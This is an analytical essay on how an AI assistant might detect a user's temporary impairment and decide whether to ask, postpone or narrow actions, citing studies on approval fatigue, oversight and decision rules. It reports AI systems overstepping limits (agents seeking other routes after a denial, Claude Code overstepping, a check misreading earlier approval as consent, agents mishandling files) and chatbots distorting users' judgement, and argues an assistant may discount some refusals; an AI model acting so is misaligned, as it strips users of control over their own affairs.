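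That is hard because people make so many trips and so few of them are drunk. NHTSA estimates that Americans make 227 billion driving trips a year, and warns that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of wrong outcomes annually. One error per thousand trips would be even more than that, at 227 million. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or roughly one trip in 1,800. A detector that was right 99.9% of the time about drunk and sober drivers alike would stop nearly all of those 127 million trips, but it would also stop about 227 million sober ones, so almost two thirds of the drivers it stopped would be sober.

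### A test before the action

An alcohol interlock avoids much of this by making the driver blow into a device. The car starts only if her breath contains little enough alcohol. NHTSA considers interlocks proven to prevent drunk driving among people with earlier convictions. They can be accurate because they measure one substance directly, but a sober driver who hasn't slept for two days will pass.

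In October 2008 Google introduced Mail Goggles, an optional Gmail feature that made people solve a few simple sums against the clock before it would send their email. By default it was active only late on weekend nights. In theory, anyone too impaired to do the sums would have to wait, whether they were drunk, tired or distraught.

There seems to be no published evaluation of whether it prevented emails that people would have regretted. An obvious weakness is that it tests only arithmetic, which may not reflect the ability a person needs for the task at hand. Other simple tests could have the same problem. A reaction test might have failed the Berlin students, who were slightly slower at night but checked the machine well, and a simple learning test might have passed the sleepless volunteers in Washington, who could learn a rule but not give it up.

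Comparing the woman's results with her own rested results would be fairer than comparing them with other people's, because some people are slow at sums even when wide awake. But Kayser and colleagues point out that results get worse with boredom and better with practice. After thirty evenings of sums, she might therefore pass easily while drunk.

An assistant needs a test of whether a person can currently recognise their own settled preferences, but no such test seems to exist. The best evidence on what a system can detect comes from people's conversations with chatbots.

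### What 1.5 million conversations revealed

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. (Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.) A small language model filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated how vulnerable each user seemed, on four levels:

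| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| None | stable, with good judgement and enough support |
| Mild | some stress, but coping well |
| Moderate | acute distress, a major disruption in life, or compromised decision-making |
| Severe | extreme vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or immediate danger |

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, which would be about 300,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate and severe cases together came to 31,222 conversations, or about one in 48. The woman would probably count as moderate tonight, if she mentioned the emergency at all.

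To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, including vulnerability. Across all 350 ratings, Opus matched the person's level exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The one-in-300 figure is also sensitive to small errors. It amounts to about 5,000 conversations, or one in 22 of those that Opus rated. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 44 severe instead of moderate, half of the reported cases would be false, and the validation would still count each of those errors as within one level. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out, since a perfect score on 50 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. Errors also occur in the other direction. In a separate check,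 the small model threw out about 9% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe for vulnerability or a related risk factor. One in 300 is a reasonable rough estimate, but Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise.

Vulnerability in this sense also differs from impairment, because the scale combines a person's state of mind with her circumstances and support. A widower in terrible distress may still read a contract well. Someone who hasn't slept for two nights but only asks for a recipe will be rated "none". Fiction can also affect the ratings. One group of conversations rated moderate consisted of long role-plays about characters in crisis, and most of those users gave no sign that the distress was their own.

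Still, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that could distort a user's judgement became more common as the vulnerability rating rose. In these conversations, the chatbot confirmed a false belief, made moral judgements for the user, or took over decisions that depended on her values. Signs that the user had actually come to believe something false, or had acted against her values, were also more common among users rated as more vulnerable.

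This is a correlation, and part of it may come from the method. The same model rated vulnerability and distortion from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could raise both ratings. Subject matter may also contribute, since people in trouble may talk about relationships more. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

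In about 50 cases closely resembling the woman's letter, users sent partners, relatives or love interests messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, and a typical reaction was "It wasn't me." Across the whole sample, only 0.018% of conversations, about one in 5,600, showed signs of actions that went against the user's values. The true rate is probably higher, because few people go back to a chatbot to report that they regret what they did.

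Users' ratings didn't expose the problem. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down, those with a risk of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their values, which they often said they regretted. When users had come to believe something false, ratings stayed above average, presumably because those users hadn't noticed.

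These ratings show that an assistant can't use a person's approval to check whether it has read her condition correctly, because if she is impaired, the impairment may be affecting her approval too. They don't prove that people prefer to have their judgement distorted, since they cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

### Why most alarms about rare states are false

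Suppose a company builds a detector for severe vulnerability that catches 90% of severe cases (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of other conversations (its specificity). About 100 of every 30,000 conversations are severe, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 5% of the remaining 29,900, or 1,495 conversations. Only 90 of its 1,585 alarms, about 6%, are correct.

With a specificity of 99.9%, there would be only about 30 false alarms, and 75% of the alarms would be right. But nobody has shown that a detector can do this for anything as vague as vulnerability. Looking for a more common state helps just as much:

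| State | How common | Alarms that are right at 95% specificity | Alarms that are right at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability, any user | 1 in 300 | 6% | 75% |
| Moderate or severe vulnerability, any user | 1 in 48 | 28% | 95% |
| A sleepless night, for the woman | 1 in 7 | 75% | 99% |

The bottom row uses the earlier assumption that she sleeps badly one night in seven. When the ordinary detector flags one of her nights as sleepless, it is as likely to be right as the excellent detector is when it flags severe vulnerability in the general public. This is an advantage for a personal assistant, which can learn how often one person has bad nights. Interlocks have the same advantage when courts order them for people who have already driven drunk.

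A second detector helps only if its mistakes differ from the first's. If two ordinary detectors erred independently, 52% of the people both flagged as severely vulnerable would actually be so. But typos and late-night use aren't independent signals, because a healthy night owl produces both.

An alarm that is usually false can still be useful if acting on it does very little harm. If 6% of alarms are correct, there are about 17 false alarms for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile if it does more than 17 times as much good in a real case as harm in a false one. Showing the number of a crisis line easily passes this test, but refusing to send someone's mail for a night may not.

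AI companies' disclosures about their own detectors fit this logic. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warned that because these events are so rare, small changes in measurement could change the figures a lot. When ChatGPT detects such signs, it points the user to crisis lines, and OpenAI may route the conversation to a model it considers safer. Anthropic described a similar system in December 2025. A classifier looks for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and if it finds them, Claude's app shows a banner with places to find human help.

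These are sensible responses to an emergency, but the woman isn't suicidal. She needs the assistant to work out that she may not be able to judge this letter tonight.

### Impaired for which decision?

Even a perfect sleep detector wouldn't show whether a person is fit to make a particular decision, because people can be fit for some decisions but not others at the same moment. The sleepless novice drivers, for instance, were still good at spotting hazards.

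Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person's capacity is judged for a particular matter at a particular time, and the cause of a lack of capacity may be temporary. Capacity depends on whether she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. An unwise decision doesn't by itself show that she lacks capacity.

At hour 22 the woman can certainly tell her assistant to cancel tomorrow's dentist appointment, because she has the one fact she needs. But accepting the job requires weighing a salary against a lease and a sick relative, and she may be able to repeat all three without being able to weigh them. An assistant that applied a single "impaired" label to her would either question the dentist cancellation or, if its designers had raised the threshold to prevent that, let the letter accepting the job go out unquestioned.

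A useful detector would estimate the chance that a person misses a given kind of mistake in her current condition. It could learn some of this from the decisions she later reverses. For example, if she returned nine of her 12 late-night purchases, that is decent evidence about her late-night shopping but almost none about how she judges job offers at that hour. She will never accept enough jobs at midnight for the assistant to learn how often she regrets them.

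### Who bears the false alarms

Some people get more false alarms than others. If an assistant's detector wrongly flags 5% of a person's conversations, someone who has 20 a week will get about one false alarm a week. A night nurse could get one every shift if the detector relies on the time of day. People who write in a second language, have a tremor, or talk openly about their depression are also likely to look impaired to a system that learned what is normal from other people. Conklin and colleagues similarly warn that the system for their submarine mustn't put sailors at a disadvantage because their normal capacity differs.

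According to AP's *Mandatory driver impairment sensors clear a funding hurdle, but are they ready?*, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an American carmakers' association, argued in 2024 that if impairment sensors in cars gave one false alarm in 10,000 trips, they could keep thousands of unimpaired people from driving each day. By NHTSA's count of trips, that rate would produce about 62,000 false alarms a day. The carmakers have an interest in avoiding the sensor requirement, but their estimate is, if anything, too low.

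People also start to ignore warnings when too many are false. Conklin and colleagues cite research in which 85% to 99.4% of alarms in hospitals and clinics were invalid, and other work showing that staff then respond more slowly to real ones. If the woman has dismissed ten mistaken warnings that she seems tired, she will probably dismiss the correct one tonight.

The worst result is a false alarm that changes how the assistant treats what she tells it. An assistant that believes she is impaired has a reason to discount her refusals, as in the earlier calculation where her "no" barely moved its estimate. If the belief is wrong, a competent adult loses some control over her own affairs and may never learn why. She should at least be able to see the assistant's estimate of her condition and correct it. Ferreira also wants such estimates to stay open to correction. But her corrections are hard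 to rely on, because a person who really is drunk will also insist that she isn't.

### What the law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to information about a person's physical or mental health, and the EU's highest court has held that this kind of protection also covers sensitive facts that can be inferred indirectly from other data. A company that concludes from a woman's messages that she is depressed or delirious is therefore probably handling health data. For a consumer assistant, the company will usually need her explicit consent, even if it means to help her, and she must be free to refuse or withdraw that consent.

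The EU's AI Act limits emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or way of moving. The Act bans this in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it classes such systems as high-risk and requires whoever uses them to inform the people concerned. A recital to the Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition, and gives the detection of tired pilots and drivers as an example.

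Under the Act, the woman's assistant may look for tiredness in her face more freely than for grief. According to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban, the emotion rules cover inferring distress from the rhythm of her keystrokes but not from the words of her emails, which aren't biometric data. If her employer supplied the assistant, the keystroke method would generally be illegal and the email method would not, at least under this Act. These distinctions are rather odd, because they have little to do with which method is more accurate or more intrusive, and her emails surely reveal more about her than her typing speed.

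American law varies by state, and many states have nothing as specific as Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023. That law covers health information that a company infers from other data, and generally requires consent unless the company needs the information to provide something the person asked for.

Consent is easiest to defend when she gives it while rested, for a stated purpose, and the company uses the result for nothing else. The company will be strongly tempted to put it to other uses, since a shop would pay well to know which nights she buys six in ten of the things she sees. Ferreira warns that an assistant that is always present can drift into surveillance without an explicit mandate. The estimate of her exhaustion is useful to her for about nine hours, so the assistant could keep it on her phone and delete it in the morning.

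## Should the system ask, and how much is an impaired person's answer worth?

An assistant that suspects a person is impaired should usually still ask her before it acts. If she refuses, it should normally stop. Her approval is enough for small or reversible actions, but if she is exhausted, it can be such weak evidence that the assistant shouldn't take a serious action on that basis alone.

### Why ask at all

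Where the woman lives is her decision, and one sleepless night doesn't transfer it to her assistant. Asking respects that.

Her answer may also contain facts the assistant lacks. She may have promised her sister on the phone that she would stay, or the new employer may have extended the deadline in a call the assistant didn't hear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) makes this a main argument for keeping people involved, because some gaps come from missing information and even a perfect model would have them. It cites an experiment in which agents that could ask for clarification succeeded up to 74% more often than agents that couldn't.

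Questions use up her attention, even when each takes only ten seconds and could prevent a wrong letter that loses her a home. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, experts tired only from the cases they handled themselves, not from those the machine took. If real people are similar, asking her about tomorrow's train makes her answer about the lease slightly worse.

### What a yes and a no are worth

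Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an answer should change an estimate. Suppose 10% of the assistant's proposals are wrong. When rested, she approves 98% of the right proposals and 2% of the wrong ones. When impaired, she approves 90% and 60%. These figures are invented, although 60% is close to the share of their own slips that participants in *Mental Fatigue* left uncorrected after two hours. Out of 1,000 proposals, we get:

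| | Rested | Impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals she approves | 882 | 810 |
| Wrong proposals she approves | 2 | 60 |
| Right proposals she refuses | 18 | 90 |
| Wrong proposals she refuses | 98 | 40 |
| Chance of error after a yes | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| Chance of error after a no | 84% | 31% |

The chance of error was 10% before the assistant asked. If the person says yes when rested, that chance falls almost to zero, but if they say yes while impaired, it falls by less than a third.

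When she is impaired, her no is more informative than her yes. A no multiplies the odds that the proposal is wrong by 0.40/0.10, or 4, while a yes multiplies the odds that it is right by only 0.90/0.60, or 1.5. (When she is rested, both factors are 49.) The difference arises because she leans towards approving when impaired, so if she says no, she has probably noticed something.

Whether a yes is enough to act on depends on the stakes. Suppose each right action gains her 1 and each wrong one loses her L. If the assistant acts on every impaired yes, she gains 810 and loses 60L, so she comes out ahead only if L is below 13.5. When she is rested, the limit is 882/2, or 441. The loss from a mistaken move abroad could easily fall between those limits, in which case her yes would justify sending the letter only if she gave it when rested. If the offer stays open until morning, acting on her yes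 tonight gains her only the benefit of accepting tonight instead of tomorrow, which is probably close to zero.

Asking an exhausted person the same question again adds little evidence. Three independent yeses would reduce the chance of error to about 3%, but the same exhaustion affects all three answers.

Asking again after a no makes a later yes less informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, points out that agents look for another route when a user denies a request. If the woman approves a wrong proposal 60% of the time and each answer is independent, she has a 1 − 0.4³, or 94%, chance of approving it at least once in three attempts. A yes obtained this way leaves a 9.4% chance that the proposal is wrong, so the assistant has learned almost nothing. After she says no, the assistant should normally not ask again until she has recovered.

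### When the refusal comes from the impairment

This rule assumes that impaired people lean towards approving and that doing nothing is safe. Neither is always true.

A man who lives alone has a high fever and is becoming confused. His assistant proposes calling a doctor, and he refuses because he doesn't want to bother anyone. Suppose the call had a 10% chance of being a mistake before he answered, and that in this state he refuses 50% of the proposals that would help him and 60% of those that would harm him. His refusal then raises the chance of a mistake to only 12%, and leaving him alone may be the most dangerous option.

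The more dangerous answer to a system's question is the one that leads to the result that is hardest to reverse. If an ambulance is already on its way and the assistant asks whether to cancel it, the dangerous answer is yes. Designers can word a question so that yes is the safe answer, as in "Shall I hold this letter until tomorrow?", which suits someone who is tapping yes to everything.

The feverish man's refusal is poor evidence, but the assistant still shouldn't ignore it. He may understand the risk and prefer to stay in bed, or the assistant may have misjudged his condition. It can reasonably break the rule against asking twice, tell him plainly what could happen if nobody comes, and ask whether he would at least let it contact someone he trusts. I would be more willing to let the assistant override a drunk man who refuses a taxi and reaches for his car keys, because he endangers other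 people too.

### How often healthy people approve bad actions

The rested woman in the example approves only 2% of wrong proposals, which is probably unrealistically low. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Thirty-four participants had to allow or deny every action. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of the others.

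Some of the extra actions may have been welcome. Thirty of the 34 people allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which is unlikely to do much harm. Without that item, the rate falls to 32%.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. One example was sending an auditor a file of raw invoices after the user had said to send only totals. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional approval prompt allowed 55.0% of the forbidden actions and 91.7% of the legitimate ones.

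If we apply those rates to an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, the results look like this:

| Person answering | Approves wrong actions | Approves right actions | Error after a yes | Error after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested woman (invented) | 2% | 98% | 0.2% | 84% |
| Yan, asked about every action | 40.3% | 94.1% | 4.5% | 53% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 6.2% | 38% |
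| Impaired woman (invented) | 60% | 90% | 6.9% | 31% |

Neither study selected participants for being impaired, yet the participants' approvals were worth about as much as the exhausted woman's. They were judging an imaginary person's errands with nothing at stake, whereas she knows her own life much better. Even so, designers shouldn't assume that a person's approval is reliable just because the person isn't impaired.

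### Approval fatigue

People who must approve many actions in a row gradually stop paying attention, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and partway through each session replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

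Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in a practice environment, so they may have cared less than they would about their own files. Fast clickers probably reach 50 prompts sooner than careful readers, which could explain part of the decline. But only a very large bias could produce a figure as low as 13.6% if people were supervising well.

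Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in normal use. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfectly attentive person would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. In the invented example, the woman approves 88% of proposals when rested and 87% when impaired, so an assistant that tracked only her approval rate would not detect her impairment.

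A better check is to plant mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests showing reviewers wrong proposals that the system will block before they take effect, and recording how many the reviewers catch. This could work for the woman's groceries on ordinary evenings, with her consent, but it would be horrible to send her a fake job offer tonight.

The number of prompts can't be the whole explanation. Another group in Yan's study first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. They then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. The groups aren't fully comparable, because people who chose "never" for an action didn't see prompts about it, and Yan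 later added some participants to this group without random assignment. Still, people may check less when they believe their own rules are protecting them.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems in April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, 16 let users limit where an agent could act, and 14 let them write rules. None of these methods gave strong protection with little effort from the user. Wang and colleagues take the industry's reliance on people as evidence that human participation works better than full automation, but companies may also like approval prompts because they are easy to build and move responsibility to the user.

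Some users tire of prompts and turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent acted on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't explain what the action would do (a few reports involved both).

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises a mostly reliable agent gets little practice at judging its work, loses track of what it is doing, and is badly prepared when it goes wrong. Her approvals may then become training data. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, developers who train on those approvals will get more summaries of that kind, and people will check even less.

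Mitchell and colleagues argue that we can't assume people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They accept that better explanations and logs help but don't expect them to solve the problem, since reading them takes the same attention that is running out. To the objection that better-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary, they answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving the ratings have stopped checking.

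The replies are good, but the evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the slogan suggests. It includes self-reports and brain recordings of people writing essays, which were presented as initial evidence. The decline within a session has better support, though the Berlin students show that even tired people don't always stop checking. The worry is that the woman had already learned to tap yes before this night, through months of approving train bookings.

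### Do assistants ask and leave decisions to people?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 language models support people's control over their own lives, using 500 simulated requests for each of six behaviours. GPT-4.1 wrote the requests. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded each answer by starting at ten points and deducting some for specified faults.

In "Ask Clarifying Questions", the user leaves out something crucial. An answer loses four points if its questions miss the most important missing information. Models averaged 24.2%, and 12 older models scored below 10% because they almost never asked questions. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus, among the newest models tested, scored between 62% and 81%.

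"Defer Important Decisions", in the sense of leaving them to the user, comes closer to the woman's case. The user asks the model to make a major life decision and says that they will act on its answer. In early trials the models consistently handed the decision back, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons why the model should decide, such as the user's stress. The average score was then 39.2%:

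| Developer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% |
| Google | 42.5% |
| Meta | 30.3% |
| OpenAI | 26.1% |
| xAI | 17.8% |

A typical answer expressed hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Scores also varied widely between models from the same company. OpenAI's o3 got 48.8% and GPT-4.1-Mini got 2.1%.

One limitation is that o3 graded its own answers, though other models acting as graders ranked the systems in nearly the same order. A larger one is that each test ends after one reply, so a model could get full marks for asking an excellent question even if it would then accept a yes from an exhausted user and send the letter. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn against treating the scores as targets, since some users would rather have an answer than another question.

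### Questions a tired person can answer

The assistant should ask about one decision at a time, even if that decision takes several actions. Accepting the job and giving up the flat take two emails but are a single decision, and two separate prompts would hide that connection. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. This may be because plans contain more to disagree with, but that is also a reason to show her the plan.

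The assistant should ask an open question before it proposes anything, because a person can't answer "What would you like to do about the job?" with a reflexive tap on "yes". Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the agent's, because people agree more readily with a recommendation they see first. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, cite experimental work in which showing advice after people had made their own judgement reduced this bias and could improve accuracy. If the woman answers "I can't think about that now", the assistant doesn't need to ask her anything more tonight.

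Before a serious step, the assistant could ask her to restate the choice in her own words, as doctors ask patients to explain an operation back to them. If she writes "I'm just replying to the recruiter", she hasn't understood that she is about to accept a job. But a correct answer doesn't show that she can weigh the facts. Mitchell and colleagues suggest questions that test this, such as what evidence would change her mind. That is a lot to ask of someone at hour 22, and they offer it as an untested proposal.

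The assistant can also do some of the restating. Hossain and colleagues compared four prompts, with 20 people using each:

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
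| The same facts, with the overall consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a yes to the last prompt would leave a 3.0% chance of error, about half the chance after a yes to the first. Most of the improvement came from adding information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further, because the adjusted difference from the full log ranged from about 20 points fewer bad approvals to four points more.

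The better prompts also took about twice as long as the short description, and people found them more demanding. Nobody seems to have tested them on exhausted people, who might give up halfway. Margondai and Mouloua argue that a system should withhold explanations when someone's mental resources are depleted, but they base this on a mathematical model and simulations. This looks risky for approvals, since the volunteers who saw the least information allowed forbidden actions most often. It would be better to drop the minor questions and keep the important one short: "You said you wanted to live near your family. This letter accepts a job abroad and commits you to leaving."

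The prompt should not preselect an option, because a highlighted "Send" button is a recommendation and the easiest thing to tap. It should give "Send now", "Hold until tomorrow" and "Decline" equal prominence and show which of them she can undo, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends for permission prompts generally.

The question also has to name the exact action, because software can treat a yes as covering more than the person agreed to. When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases of Claude Code overstepping, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent. If the woman says yes to "Shall I reply to the recruiter?", the assistant may thank him and say she will answer soon, but may not accept the job.

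## Should the system postpone decisions or do less until the person recovers?

An assistant should postpone a serious decision if the person will probably recover soon and waiting would do little harm. If waiting would do more harm, the assistant should temporarily limit itself to actions that are low-stakes, reversible or explicitly authorised. It should carry on as usual only where its record is very good and a mistake would do little harm.

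### Four policies for one letter

The assistant can send the letter accepting the job without asking the woman. It can ask her now and do what she says, or postpone the decision and ask her after she has slept. It can also do less, for example by thanking the recruiter and asking for another week.

As before, accepting is worth +1 if the model is right about her and −4 if it is wrong, and doing nothing is worth 0. Under the approval rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, she allows 62% of good actions and 12% of bad ones tonight (β = 2). After a rest (β = 0.25), she allows 98% of good actions and almost no bad ones.

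Suppose narrowing yields +0.6 if the model is right, because the offer stays alive, and −0.2 if it is wrong, because she has encouraged an employer she doesn't want. Suppose also that waiting destroys either 20% or 60% of the benefit of a good action. With q as the chance that the model is wrong, the average results are:

| Policy | Formula | q = 2% | q = 10% | q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 1 − 5q | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
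| Ask now | 0.62 − 1.10q | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Postpone, delay costs 20% | 0.79(1 − q) | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Postpone, delay costs 60% | 0.39(1 − q) | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Narrow | 0.6 − 0.8q | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

At a 2% error rate, acting is best. At 10%, postponing is best if delay does little harm. If delay does a lot of harm, narrowing is best, but asking or acting would do about as well. At 30%, postponing is best if delay does little harm and narrowing is best if it does a lot, while acting does real harm. When delay does little harm, the best choice changes from acting to postponing at an error rate of about 5%. When delay does a lot of harm, acting remains best until about 9.5%.

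An assistant may not know its true error rate. Suppose delay does little harm and the assistant acts because it believes its error rate is 2%, when it is really 30%. It loses 0.50 on average, whereas postponing would have gained 0.55, a difference of 1.05. If it instead postpones because it believes the rate is 30%, when it is really 2%, it gives up only 0.13. An assistant with no track record on job offers should therefore lean towards waiting.

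The table assumes that rest fully restores her judgement and that delay harms only good actions. Its figures for narrowing and delay are invented. Wängberg and colleagues also consider this kind of approval rule typically unrealistic, and the results for asking depend heavily on it. If she instead misses 61% of bad actions but refuses only 2% of good ones, like the exhausted person described earlier, the value of asking her changes. At a 2% error rate it is worth 0.91, narrowly better than acting. At 10% it is worth 0.64, easily better than narrowing, but at 30% it is worth −0.05, which is worse than doing nothing.

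Higher stakes also favour waiting. If a mistake does 20 units of harm instead of 4, the value of acting at a 2% error rate drops to 0.58, while the value of postponing stays at 0.77 when delay does little harm. A mistaken move abroad is probably closer to the 20-unit case.

The assistant can also combine policies. The most useful thing it can do for her tonight may be to send the recruiter a polite email asking for more time. If the recruiter agrees to another week, waiting may reduce the benefit by 20% instead of 60%. At a 10% error rate, this raises the value of the best policy from 0.52 to 0.71.

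### Sorting actions by the cost of a mistake

The simplest way to build narrowing is to sort actions by stakes, reversibility, urgency and prior authorisation. If the offer stays open until Friday, the woman's evening might look like this:

| Action | Cost of a mistake | Can she undo it? | Can it wait? | Authorised earlier? | Tonight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebook tomorrow's train | €40 | Partly | No | Yes | Do it |
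| Pay the electricity bill due today | Small | Usually | No | Yes | Do it |
| Ask the recruiter for another week | Small | Mostly | Perhaps not | No | Ask her, then send |
| Accept the job | Very large | Hardly | Yes | No | Hold |
| Give notice on the flat | Very large | Only if the landlord agrees | Yes | No | Hold |

The assistant goes ahead with low-stakes actions the person has authorised and postpones high-stakes ones that can wait. If an action is both urgent and hard to undo, the assistant looks for a smaller step that keeps the choice open and asks her about that step.

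*AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents hold back when they should, uses similar criteria. An agent should stop before irreversible actions with substantial financial, reputational, medical or legal consequences, especially when a request goes well beyond the usual scope, such as by covering a whole team instead of one person. The agent passes if it refuses or flags the high-stakes part, so it can still do the harmless part.

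Sorting actions by whether they can be reversed fails when small steps add up. The assistant might ask the landlord about the notice period, get a quote from a removal firm and tell the recruiter she is excited. Each message looks reversible, but by morning the landlord may have promised the flat to someone else.

The labels can also be wrong. If the value model that wrongly predicts she wants to leave also rates the stakes, it may label giving up the flat as minor. Designers should base the labels on facts outside the value model, such as the amount of money involved, the notice period and whether a message creates a contract.

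### Preparing for the worst of several value models

A system can also keep several plausible value models and choose an action that does tolerably under all of them. Two rules for this are easy to confuse, as *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out. Maximin picks the action whose worst result is best. Minimax regret looks at how far each action falls short of the best one available under each model, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest:

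regret of action a under model m = value of the best action under m − value of a under m

The same numbers as before show the difference:

| Action | She wants to go | She wants to stay | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | +1 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| Ask for another week | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A system that follows maximin does nothing, because every other action could leave her slightly worse off. If it follows minimax regret instead, it asks for another week, which is more sensible.

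*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes the same failure of maximin. It considers a planner who knows the value of the present policy but only a range for the value of a proposed one. In its setting, the bottom of that range is always below the present policy's value, so maximin keeps the present policy whatever the evidence. Minimax regret adopts the new policy if the midpoint of the range is above the present policy's value.

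Minimax regret ignores how likely each model is. Suppose a designer adds a far-fetched model in which any message to this employer would be worth −10 to the woman. Both letters then have a regret of 10, so the system stays silent, even if the new model has only one chance in a million of being true. Leaving out a model can be just as bad. If every model in the set assumes that she wants to go, the rule gives the system no reason to avoid accepting. Designers therefore still have to choose a sensible set of models, and they may fail to think of one that matters.

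*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) extends the definition to plans with many steps, where the possible models can differ both in their rewards and in their descriptions of how the world works. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the rule to train agents against an adversary that looks for the situations they handle worst. Finding the exact best plan may be impractical, so the paper also analyses versions in which neither the agent nor the adversary finds its exact optimum.

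### Penalising lost options

If an assistant can't tell what the woman wants, it can at least try not to make many different things harder to get. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) turned this idea into a penalty:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here, s is the present situation, a is a possible action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the best the agent could do from then on if it pursued only goal i. The agent subtracts a multiple of the penalty from the value it expects, usually after dividing the penalty by the total Qᵢ for doing nothing (*Low impact agency*, 2023).

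For example, suppose doing nothing tonight leaves scores of 10 for living near her family, 8 for working abroad and 10 for keeping her savings, a total of 28. Accepting the job and giving up the flat changes them to 3, 10 and 7. The total change is 7 + 2 + 3 = 12, and dividing it by 28 gives a penalty of 0.43. Asking for another week only raises the score for working abroad from 8 to 9, so its penalty is 0.04.

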